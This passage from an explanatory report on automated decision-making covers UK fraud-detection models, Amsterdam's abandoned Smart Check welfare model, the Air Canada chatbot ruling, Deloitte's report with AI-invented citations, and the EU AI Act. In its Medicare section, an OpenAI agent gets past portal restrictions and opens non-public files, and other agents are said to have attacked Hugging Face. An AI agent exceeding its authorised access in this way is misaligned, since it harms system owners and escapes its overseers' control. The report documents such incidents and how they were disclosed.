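The department has used a similar model for longer on Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first full payment. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that campaigners obtained internal documents in which the department's analysts had found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people. Across this model and several pilot tools, the differences involved age, nationality, relationship status and reported illness. The Administrative Fairness Lab also says that earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and people who were not British.

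The department defends the advances model by saying it is about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*). The direct savings are modest. The model helped staff reject about 7,000 requests in three years and saved less than £5 million, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. The IMA, a citizens' rights watchdog, looked into possible discrimination by nationality and closed the matter in August 2026 without further action (*DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026).

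Flagging one group more often than another is not always unfair, because errors may be more common in that group. A useful test is to compare how often flags turn out to be wrong in each group. In HMRC's figures, for example, 90% of enquiries in Northern Ireland were false alarms, compared with about 60% elsewhere. The difference came from the route people took home, not their honesty. A similar comparison for Universal Credit would show whether some groups, such as disabled claimants, go through more reviews that find nothing. It could still miss some unfairness, because reviewers may look harder for errors in some groups.

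The department says it must keep some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. It has also refused to publish the results of its trials of machine learning on advances, because fraudsters could use the information (Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*). Burrell recognised this as one motive for secrecy, which is reasonable for criteria that people can get around. If changing bank accounts triggered a review, a fraudster who knew this would keep the same account.

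The argument is much weaker for error rates. A fraudster learns almost nothing from the fact that 79% of reviews find no error, or that the figure is higher for one age group. The department has already published a fairness assessment of the advances model for the year to March 2025. Amsterdam set some precedent for going further when it tested a welfare model and then dropped it. Claimants in Britain generally have to rely on the department's account of how well its models work. By spring 2026 the government's public register of algorithms had 125 entries, of which 11 mentioned fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government lacks ambition to fight tax fraud, says PAC* (2026).

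### What it costs to leave errors alone

The MPs on the Public Accounts Committee who complained about that register also think the government uses data too little. They estimate that fraud and error cost taxpayers between £55 billion and £81 billion a year, most of it in tax and welfare, according to Computer Weekly. The government thinks data analytics could save up to £6 billion of that.

Errors in child benefit can go unnoticed for years because a parent can claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child is 16. If the pilot sample was typical, 1.1% of the 6.9 million families who receive the benefit, or about 77,000, may be ineligible because they have left the country. Some of them simply forgot to tell HMRC, and they owe more the longer it takes HMRC to notice. Abandoning the match because of the 2025 suspensions would therefore be under-trust. The National Audit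 Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reaches the same conclusion.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is extending this kind of search to bank accounts. In October 2026 it issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or a long stay abroad. It expects the new power to save £1.2 billion by 2030–31. The DWP says in *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. HMRC also knew that its travel data alone proved nothing, so claimants' protection will depend on what staff check before they act.

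Departments can use the same methods to find people who are owed money. The DWP uses a model to identify child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that it keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears (the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*). Since October 2025, HMRC has been looking for families who may have missed out on child benefit for home-educated teenagers because of a drafting mistake in a 2014 change to the law (LITRG's *Backdated child benefit payments HMRC correction exercise*).

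Those families had gone without the benefit for up to 11 years. A parent whose payment stops will see the gap in her bank account and phone HMRC, but one who never received it may have no reason to call.

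## Amsterdam: a welfare model tested and then dropped

Unlike HMRC, Amsterdam's city government checked whether a model would harm people it wrongly flagged before letting it select welfare applications for investigation. The model, Smart Check, seemed fair on past applications. When the city tried it on new ones in 2023, its errors fell on different groups, and the city dropped it.

Few governments have let outsiders examine such a model so closely. The city gave code, documents and several versions of Smart Check to Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms. Lighthouse Reports worked on the investigation with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The journalists could not see individual records under data protection law, so the city ran the tests they designed and sent back totals. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to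 build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, this required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all its own earlier results.

### What the city wanted from it

A caseworker reads each new welfare application in Amsterdam and can refer doubtful ones to the enforcement department. Investigators there can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced, and the investigation may delay her payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city adviser in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes the joint investigation's main article.

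Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year it emerged that the national government had used an algorithm to profile parents who received childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's officials hoped a better model would let them investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it picked. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought up to 125 people would avoid debt collection, because the city would catch mistakes before paying out money it would later have to reclaim.

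Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department, where an employee was meant to check whether it needed investigating. A second employee would then investigate, and a third, from another department, would make the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms.

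The model was an explainable boosting machine, which calculates a separate contribution from each input, and sometimes from pairs of inputs, and adds them up to produce the score. The city chose it because staff could see how much an applicant's assets or addresses raised her score, which they could not do with most machine-learning models. This removed much of the opacity that comes from complexity. But a list of contributions doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes about women than about men. To find that out, the city had to investigate flagged applications and compare the results between groups.

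### Bias in the first version

The city ran the first version on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the model's inputs had not prevented these disparities, because the remaining inputs differed between the groups.

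The direction of such a bias can depend on which of several measures is used. The table gives Lighthouse's results for the first version.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

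Applicants without Dutch citizenship fared worse on the first three measures, but Dutch citizens fared worse on the last, because the model was more likely to be wrong when it flagged a Dutch citizen. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That choice has a drawback. The percentages imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch citizens in the data did not need investigating, compared with about 403 of every 1,000 other applicants. Suppose the city had reduced wrongful flags among the others to the Dutch level of 137 per 1,000. The model would then be fair by the city's measure, but an applicant who did not need investigating would have a 34% chance of being flagged if she was not Dutch (137 of 403) and a 26% chance if she was (137 of 530). If the model still flagged as many of the right people, only 28% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants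 would be wrong, and the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that are wrong would widen from 6 percentage points to 12.

Lighthouse points out that this kind of conflict is unavoidable when one group's applications need investigating more often than another's. It is uncertain whether that was true in Amsterdam, because the model learned which applications were worth investigating from past staff decisions, and the city admitted that these were open to subjective interpretation.

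### How reweighting worked

The city corrected the model by reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whom did. The city could count each of the 40 as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, so that each group contributes 50. Among people who did not need investigating, it would count each Western case as about 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the weighted data, and inputs that correlate with nationality are less useful for prediction.

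This worked on past data. The gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had also tested the caseworkers' selection for bias, which organisations seldom do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the first model's pattern.

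The city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse found that the first version already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

### The live pilot

Nearly 1,600 applications went through the corrected model in the spring and summer of 2023. This time it was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. It was meant to send fewer people for investigation than caseworkers had, but it sent more. The cases it picked were about as likely to need investigating as those the caseworkers picked.

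The city's own summary, on its research platform openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. In it, the city says the model appeared to do better than the old method and produce fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. In the register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city lists Smart Check as out of use but still says that it selects applications better than staff do.

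It may be impossible to settle this, because the sources disagree on whether the pilot allowed a direct comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse is right, both sides are comparing the pilot with an earlier period that had different applicants. Either way, the pilot is poor evidence that Smart Check was better than the people it was meant to replace.

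### Why the correction did not last

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. This made its scores too high for ordinary applicants. If only 7% of new applications needed investigating, one that just reached the threshold of 0.56 would have roughly a 9% chance of needing it. The city could have dealt with this by raising the threshold.

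Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain. One plausible cause is that the training data included only people the city had already chosen to investigate. The weights corrected a gap between nationalities in that unusual group. If the gap was smaller among applicants in general, the weights would overcorrect and shift the errors onto Dutch nationals. The city had also chosen the correction because it closed the gap in data the city already held, so the new applicants were a much harder test.

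This doesn't explain why the first version's bias against men became a bias against women, even though the city had not reweighted for gender. The weights for nationality may have had side effects, as they did for parents. The pool of applicants may also have changed, or the staff who judged whether a flag was right may have applied different standards.

Chance may have played a part too. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. With more wrongful flags overall, chance would be a less likely explanation. It was therefore reasonable for the city to call the bias analysis inconclusive, and also to stop using a model that might be discriminating.

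### The objection to the aim

The city had presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. After two more meetings, the committee advised in March 2022 that the experiment should stop. It objected to using characteristics such as age as signs of risk. It also thought that processing so much personal data to find irregularities was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Finally, it thought the city was using algorithms on its residents without enough transparency or democratic control.

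The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the committee would ever have supported Smart Check, and said there was "too much emotion in that group". He may be right about the committee's mood, but a better model would not have answered most of its argument. Out of 1,000 applications, a model that never made a mistake would flag the 30 fraudulent ones and leave the other 970 applicants alone, which is what the officials wanted. It would still have scored all 1,000 people as possible suspects, and they would have had no say in whether the city should do so.

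The claim about proportionality is open to challenge. Caseworkers already read every application, and most of what the model used was in the file. The 3% covers only fraud, but the city was also looking for honest mistakes, which can leave people in debt. A member of the committee might reply that having a caseworker read her file is different from having a model compare her with people the city once investigated. Whether that difference matters is a political question, but even the elected city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. One council member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking it.

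Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also opposed the project. He warned that a model corrected for nationality could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

Safeguards may do little to win over people who object to the aim. In a study of benefit recipients' views on AI in welfare decisions, a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and left their basic rejection unchanged, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*.

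### What stopping achieved

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. De Koning had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The elected council backed the alderman's decision in April 2024.

Testing had kept the harm small. The most biased version never affected a real applicant, and the corrected one handled fewer than 1,600 applications. By comparison, HMRC had stopped 23,794 payments. Consultation achieved less, because it changed the inputs but not the decision to go ahead. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, one of the bodies that had approved the project. If the projected savings had been real, the model would have paid for itself in about three months, so the experiment was reasonable to try. IJmker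 recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to deal with people in person.

Applicants went back to a selection process that, by the city's own analysis, was biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, saw returning to that process as a decision in itself, though the city had not treated it as one. The city had required near-certainty that the model did not discriminate, but it had no such certainty about its caseworkers. A stricter standard for software can be justified if a fault in a model affects everyone in the same way while the mistakes of individual caseworkers cancel out, but in Amsterdam the caseworkers' mistakes had not cancelled out.

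### What the city has done since

Harry Bodaar, the city's welfare policy adviser, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI again to evaluate welfare applicants. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. It has also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by mid-2025 had postponed it several times.

Groot Wassink described other measures in a mid-2024 letter to the elected council (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*). He promised lower fines and said the city would not label people who make small mistakes as fraudsters. A second person checks every decision on a welfare application. This check may catch a wrongful refusal, but it comes too late to prevent a needless investigation.

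The most useful measure for detecting bias was a planned pilot that would add random checks to the investigations staff open on suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's files contain errors, regardless of what caseworkers think of the applicants, and so provide the evidence missing from Smart Check's training data. They would also mean investigating some people whom nobody suspects.

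Complaints are a poor substitute, because a welfare applicant, like a refused borrower, sees only her own case. From 2021 to 2023, the city's complaints team received 301 complaints about how social services staff had treated people. Since 2020, it had recorded only four complaints with "discrimination" in the subject.

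## Companies held to output they could not check

Deployers, too, are vulnerable when they have to answer for output that they did not check or had no good way of checking. Amsterdam found the faults in Smart Check through a pilot, but Air Canada learned of a fault in its website's chatbot from a passenger who wanted a refund. Lenders and insurers can often leave the person affected to bear the consequences of an error, but the airline had to pay.

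### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt, who had to fly there from Vancouver, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back and applied for the discount on 17 November. The following February, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt and the airline still could not agree on a refund.

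Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small disputes. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the claim as negligent misrepresentation. To win, a customer must show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right rule on the linked page, but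 Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal the relevant text.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. On the tribunal's own figures, the damages should have been $670.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted tickets would have cost. The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.

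Moffatt over-relied on the chatbot by Raees and Papangelis's test, because its advice was wrong. The tribunal still found the reliance reasonable, since a customer had no way of knowing which part of the website was accurate. Under its reasoning, a company that offers a chatbot is liable for losses caused by a customer's over-trust in it. But the customer must be able to prove what the chatbot said. Moffatt had a screenshot as proof and waited 15 months for $812.

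The ruling offers little guidance on opaque models, because the chatbot may have been a simple scripted one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT. The tribunal also did not decide how much testing would count as reasonable care. The airline could have checked the chatbot's answers against its own refund rules, but customers ask the same question in many ways. If one phrasing in 1,000 produced a wrong answer, a test of 500 questions would have a 61% chance of missing the fault, and staff would need to ask about 3,000 questions for a 95% chance of finding it.

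### Invented references in a Deloitte report

Deloitte Australia's mistake was much easier to check for. In 2025 the consulting firm gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a report citing academic works that do not exist. The contract was worth 439,000 Australian dollars, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*.

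The report assessed the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet the conditions for their benefits. The department had asked for a review of problems with the system, although the headline of Paoli's *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (2025) presents the work as help for a crackdown on welfare. Deloitte found many problems, as City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report* explains. They included software defects and rules that were hard to trace back to the legislation.

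Academics noticed the false references, which neither Deloitte nor the department had noticed before publication. Emails that DEWR later released include a press enquiry on behalf of a "welfare academic" who questioned works the report attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, including a book on the benefits agency Centrelink. Storyboard18 reports that Christopher Rudge of the University of Sydney identified the errors as hallucinations, meaning false content that an AI system generates. The Australian Financial Review published the academics' concerns on 22 August. Five days later, according to a second set of emails from DEWR, the newspaper's journalist also asked the department about citations of court cases. By then the Department of Finance was also asking Deloitte about the report.

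Region reports that a corrected version, published on 3 October, removed more than a dozen of the original errors. According to BusinessNow, it acknowledged for the first time that Deloitte had used a set of tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and apologised to the department in a letter of 14 October (Deloitte, 2025). The corrected version also needed correcting, and DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) carries a notice that the department replaced it on 3 February 2026.

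Deloitte was the deployer, and the department was a client that did not know it was relying on AI. The mistake was simple to catch. Looking up 150 references at five minutes each would take one person under 13 hours, a small expense in a contract of this size. The findings about the system are harder to check, because an outsider would need access to it. If the tools had also misdescribed how the system applied a rule, an academic could not have discovered the error using a library catalogue.

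The refund went to the department, but jobseekers also had an interest in the report. Its finding that penalty rules were hard to trace to the law is useful to someone disputing a penalty, but the invented references gave anyone who disliked that finding a reason to dismiss it. The department does not seem to have dismissed the finding, since it says it has begun work on the report's urgent recommendations.

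### Contracts, updates and insurance

Air Canada and Deloitte could have checked specific statements against a refund policy or a library catalogue. A deployer that buys access to a model on someone else's servers has fewer ways to check the model itself, because it can send questions and read the answers but normally cannot examine the training data or the weights. The provider can also update the model without the deployer noticing, so earlier test results may no longer hold. HMRC had a similar problem when its staff changed the travel match after the pilot had tested it.

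Occasional rechecks may not reveal the change. Suppose a company has found that 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and an update raises this to 3%. If staff recheck 100 answers, they have about a one in five chance of finding no more than one mistake, which is what they expected. Some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a while but eventually withdraw it.

When a fault causes losses, a company may recover only a small part of them under its contract with the vendor. Software vendors commonly cap their liability to a company at the fees it paid over a period such as a year. If a company pays $60,000 a year for a chatbot and a fault leads to 1,000 awards the size of Moffatt's, it owes its customers $812,000 and recovers at most $60,000 under such a cap. The cap does not bind those customers, just as Workday's contracts do not bind job applicants.

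Professional firms also have caps on their liability. Deloitte's letter of apology includes a note at the foot that a scheme under Australia's professional standards legislation limits the firm's liability. The limit probably made no difference here, because the firm settled by refunding part of a modest fee. It could matter to a client that acts on bad advice and loses far more than the fee it paid.

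Insurance could cover some of the rest, but in 2026 insurers began to exclude losses from AI. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusions matter most to a company whose chatbot defames someone or gives dangerous instructions. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, which usually falls under professional liability cover, and a single claim for $812 would be too small for most policies. If a policy excludes everything that arises from AI, the company and its insurer may also disagree about whether an employee or a chatbot caused a mistake in a document they wrote together.

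Large buyers have more ways to deal with these gaps. A vendor that wants an airline's business may agree to give notice of updates, allow independent tests or accept a higher cap. A travel agency with five employees usually has to take the standard terms. Testing is also a greater burden for the agency. Running 3,000 test questions at two minutes each takes one employee 100 hours, or two and a half weeks, whether the chatbot serves 1,000 customers or a million. Small hospitals faced the same difficulty with sepsis alerts. But bargaining power helps only if a company uses it, and both Air Canada and Deloitte had the means to check the output.

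### What checking costs

A company can also lose money by checking too much, or by refusing to use a system that would serve it well. Suppose a company receives 10,000 questions a month, and each answer costs it $4 from an employee or 10 cents from a chatbot. The chatbot gets 100 answers wrong, and each error costs a customer $650. Only five of the 100 customers claim compensation, and the company pays each $812.

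An employee can check an answer for $2 and always catches any mistake in it. Questions about prices and refunds make up a tenth of all questions but account for 80 of the 100 mistakes. With these figures, the company has these choices.

| Who answers and who checks | Monthly cost to the company | Loss left with customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees answer everything | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
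| Chatbot answers, employees check everything | $21,000 | $0 | $21,000 |
| Chatbot answers, employees check prices and refunds | $3,812 | $12,350 | $16,162 |
| Chatbot answers, nobody checks | $5,060 | $61,750 | $66,810 |

A company that distrusts the chatbot too much to use it pays $19,000 more than one that checks every answer. A company that checks nothing pays almost $16,000 less than one that checks everything, but only because 95 customers bear their own losses. Checking the riskiest tenth of the answers costs the company less than checking none, because it avoids four of the five claims.

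The figures are invented, and the first two rows are too favourable because real employees make mistakes too. Checking also delays replies to customers. Comparing the last two rows shows that the company saves only $1,248 a month by checking the riskiest answers, while its customers save $49,400, so the company may not bother to find out which answers those are.

Firms lose out when they reject a tool that works, as the recruitment company in the Philippines would have if it had trusted its recruiters' forecast. Like the company in the table, it could find out whether the system worked only by trying it and counting the results.

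### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Air Canada chose to use a chatbot and Deloitte chose to use GPT-4o. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare scheme, made no such choice about the AI system that got into one of its websites in June 2026. OpenAI was running the system, an unreleased agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as opening web pages. It had the task of researching public spending on medicine. The agent got past restrictions on Medicare's statistics portal and opened files that were not public. (Australia's Medicare is a universal health insurance scheme, unrelated to the American one.)

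The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The people most affected were the staff who had to investigate and the researchers and academics who use the portal, which the agency took offline.

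Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November to reconstruct who knew about the incident. The dates below are in Australian time, and other accounts date the breach to 18 June.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
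| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing its agents' past activity, after other OpenAI agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. It then waited at least 29 days before telling Services Australia, which it did by writing to an inbox for security tips from the public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. He also wanted investigators to find out why the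 government's own systems had not detected the breach.

The public had to wait for the government as well as for OpenAI. Services Australia's head of information security, Garrett McDonald, wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither would publish anything without the other's consent. The portal had been offline for three days by then, so the agency probably had less reason to keep the weakness quiet until it was fixed.

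### The parliamentary inquiry

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee on AI. He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone but had since learned that it was better to give partial information early, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical contacts rather than ministers.

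Kwon also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it. Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI that required a warning and no decision to appeal, whereas Gene Lokken's family had a letter telling them that payments would stop. Services Australia depended on OpenAI, which had caused the problem, to look for it and report it.

OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training and notifies organisations before it fully understands what happened. Kwon told the committee this allowed the company to alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours. The example is encouraging, but it comes from OpenAI itself, which was under intense scrutiny at the time.

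OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon supported such rules in other countries too. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* reports that, after an earlier incident, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour by models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws would not cover such events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

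### Redress for outsiders

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned into the breach. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations neither create a duty to report nor set a start date.

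A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within 48 hours of recording the incident on 12 August, Services Australia would have heard 27 days earlier, but still eight weeks after the breach. Shortening those eight weeks depends on how closely a company watches its agents. A deadline could discourage a company from looking for incidents if it risks penalties only for those it finds.

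The government also plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to report quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes a proposed "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model causes harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would be easier to prove than an offence that depends on the company's intent.

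The question of intent is hard to avoid under existing law. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing before the Medicare breach became public, noted that Australia's Criminal Code covers unauthorised changes to data in a computer. OpenAI admitted in its email that the agent had created a small test file on the server, but the company says it did not intend the agent's actions. Discussing another attack by OpenAI's models under American law, the legal scholar Ryan Calo said a company would have to be "at least reckless" and doubted that a criminal case would succeed (Tech Policy Lab, *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, 2026).

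Australian police may not have considered the question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says they opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences. The article is partly machine-compiled, so it is a weak source.

Fines and prosecutions would punish a company but would not compensate an organisation for the time its staff spend investigating. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. Services Australia had round-the-clock security analysts and specialist testers, and still needed five days to confirm what the email described. A small business with one part-time technician might mistake the same message for spam.

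## Laws that give each party its own duties and rights

Services Australia had no contract with OpenAI, and job applicants have none with Workday. The European Union's AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, and affected people a few rights, whether or not the parties have dealt with one another. Most of the duties apply only to uses the act classes as high-risk. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, these include filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness, deciding who gets public benefits, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Some AI in medical devices is also classed as high-risk.

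Other tools can do similar harm but may fall outside the act. An insurer that uses a prediction to end payment for nursing care, as UnitedHealth's customers allege, is not obviously assessing risk or setting a price. The act would cover this use more clearly if the insurer acted for a public authority. HMRC's travel match would probably not count as AI even in an EU country, because it followed a fixed rule and the act covers systems that infer how to produce their output. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that simple software outside the definition can also cause significant harm, which is just as hard for victims to prove.

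Suppose a private company in Lyon gets 400 applications for a job, and its recruiter reads the 40 that a screening tool ranks highest. The tool ranks a well-qualified applicant 200th because it does not recognise her foreign diploma. Her rights under the act depend partly on when the vendor put the tool on the market.

### Duties postponed to 2027 and 2028

The duties for AI used in hiring, credit and benefits were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in medical devices and other regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes the delay largely to technical standards and official guidance that were not ready. Companies had reason to complain, because they needed both to know how to comply. Several member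 states had also failed to appoint all their supervisory authorities.

Tools already on sale may stay exempt for longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the act will apply to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems for private companies have no such deadline. If the vendor launched the Lyon company's tool in 2026 and never significantly redesigns it, the company could still be using it in 2035 without owing applicants any of these protections. Vendors update hiring software often, so they and applicants are likely to disagree about which updates are significant.

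### What vendors must tell deployers

A provider must supply instructions that help the deployer interpret a high-risk system's output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these instructions must contain, including the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the measures of accuracy used, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe the human oversight the system needs and any changes to the system that the provider has already planned.

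Article 13 would reduce the secrecy that deployers face. A hospital buying a sepsis alert would learn of any conditions known to make it less accurate. But the provider can report only what it knows, and Article 13 does not require it to test its system at every customer's site. Researchers compared nine hospitals to discover that Epic's first model did worse in those with more cancer patients.

The instructions must cover performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", which gives vendors some room to leave it out. The amended act now allows providers and deployers of any AI system to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. However, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that this wider permission does not require them to look for bias.

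If the vendor knows that its tool recognises only some countries' diplomas, the Lyon company should learn this from the instructions. Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see those instructions.

### What deployers must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must also tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system on them.

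The applicant benefits most from the company's duty to tell her that it is using such a system, even if the system only assists with the decision. Derek Mobley had to guess from the time of an email that such a system was in use. But the notice does not have to include what the tool did with her application.

Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This would help professional users such as the social workers who were accountable for AI-drafted notes but had received little training. A more general duty, which already applies to all AI, has become weaker. Providers and deployers now only have to support their staff in developing a sufficient understanding of AI, whereas before they had to ensure that staff had it.

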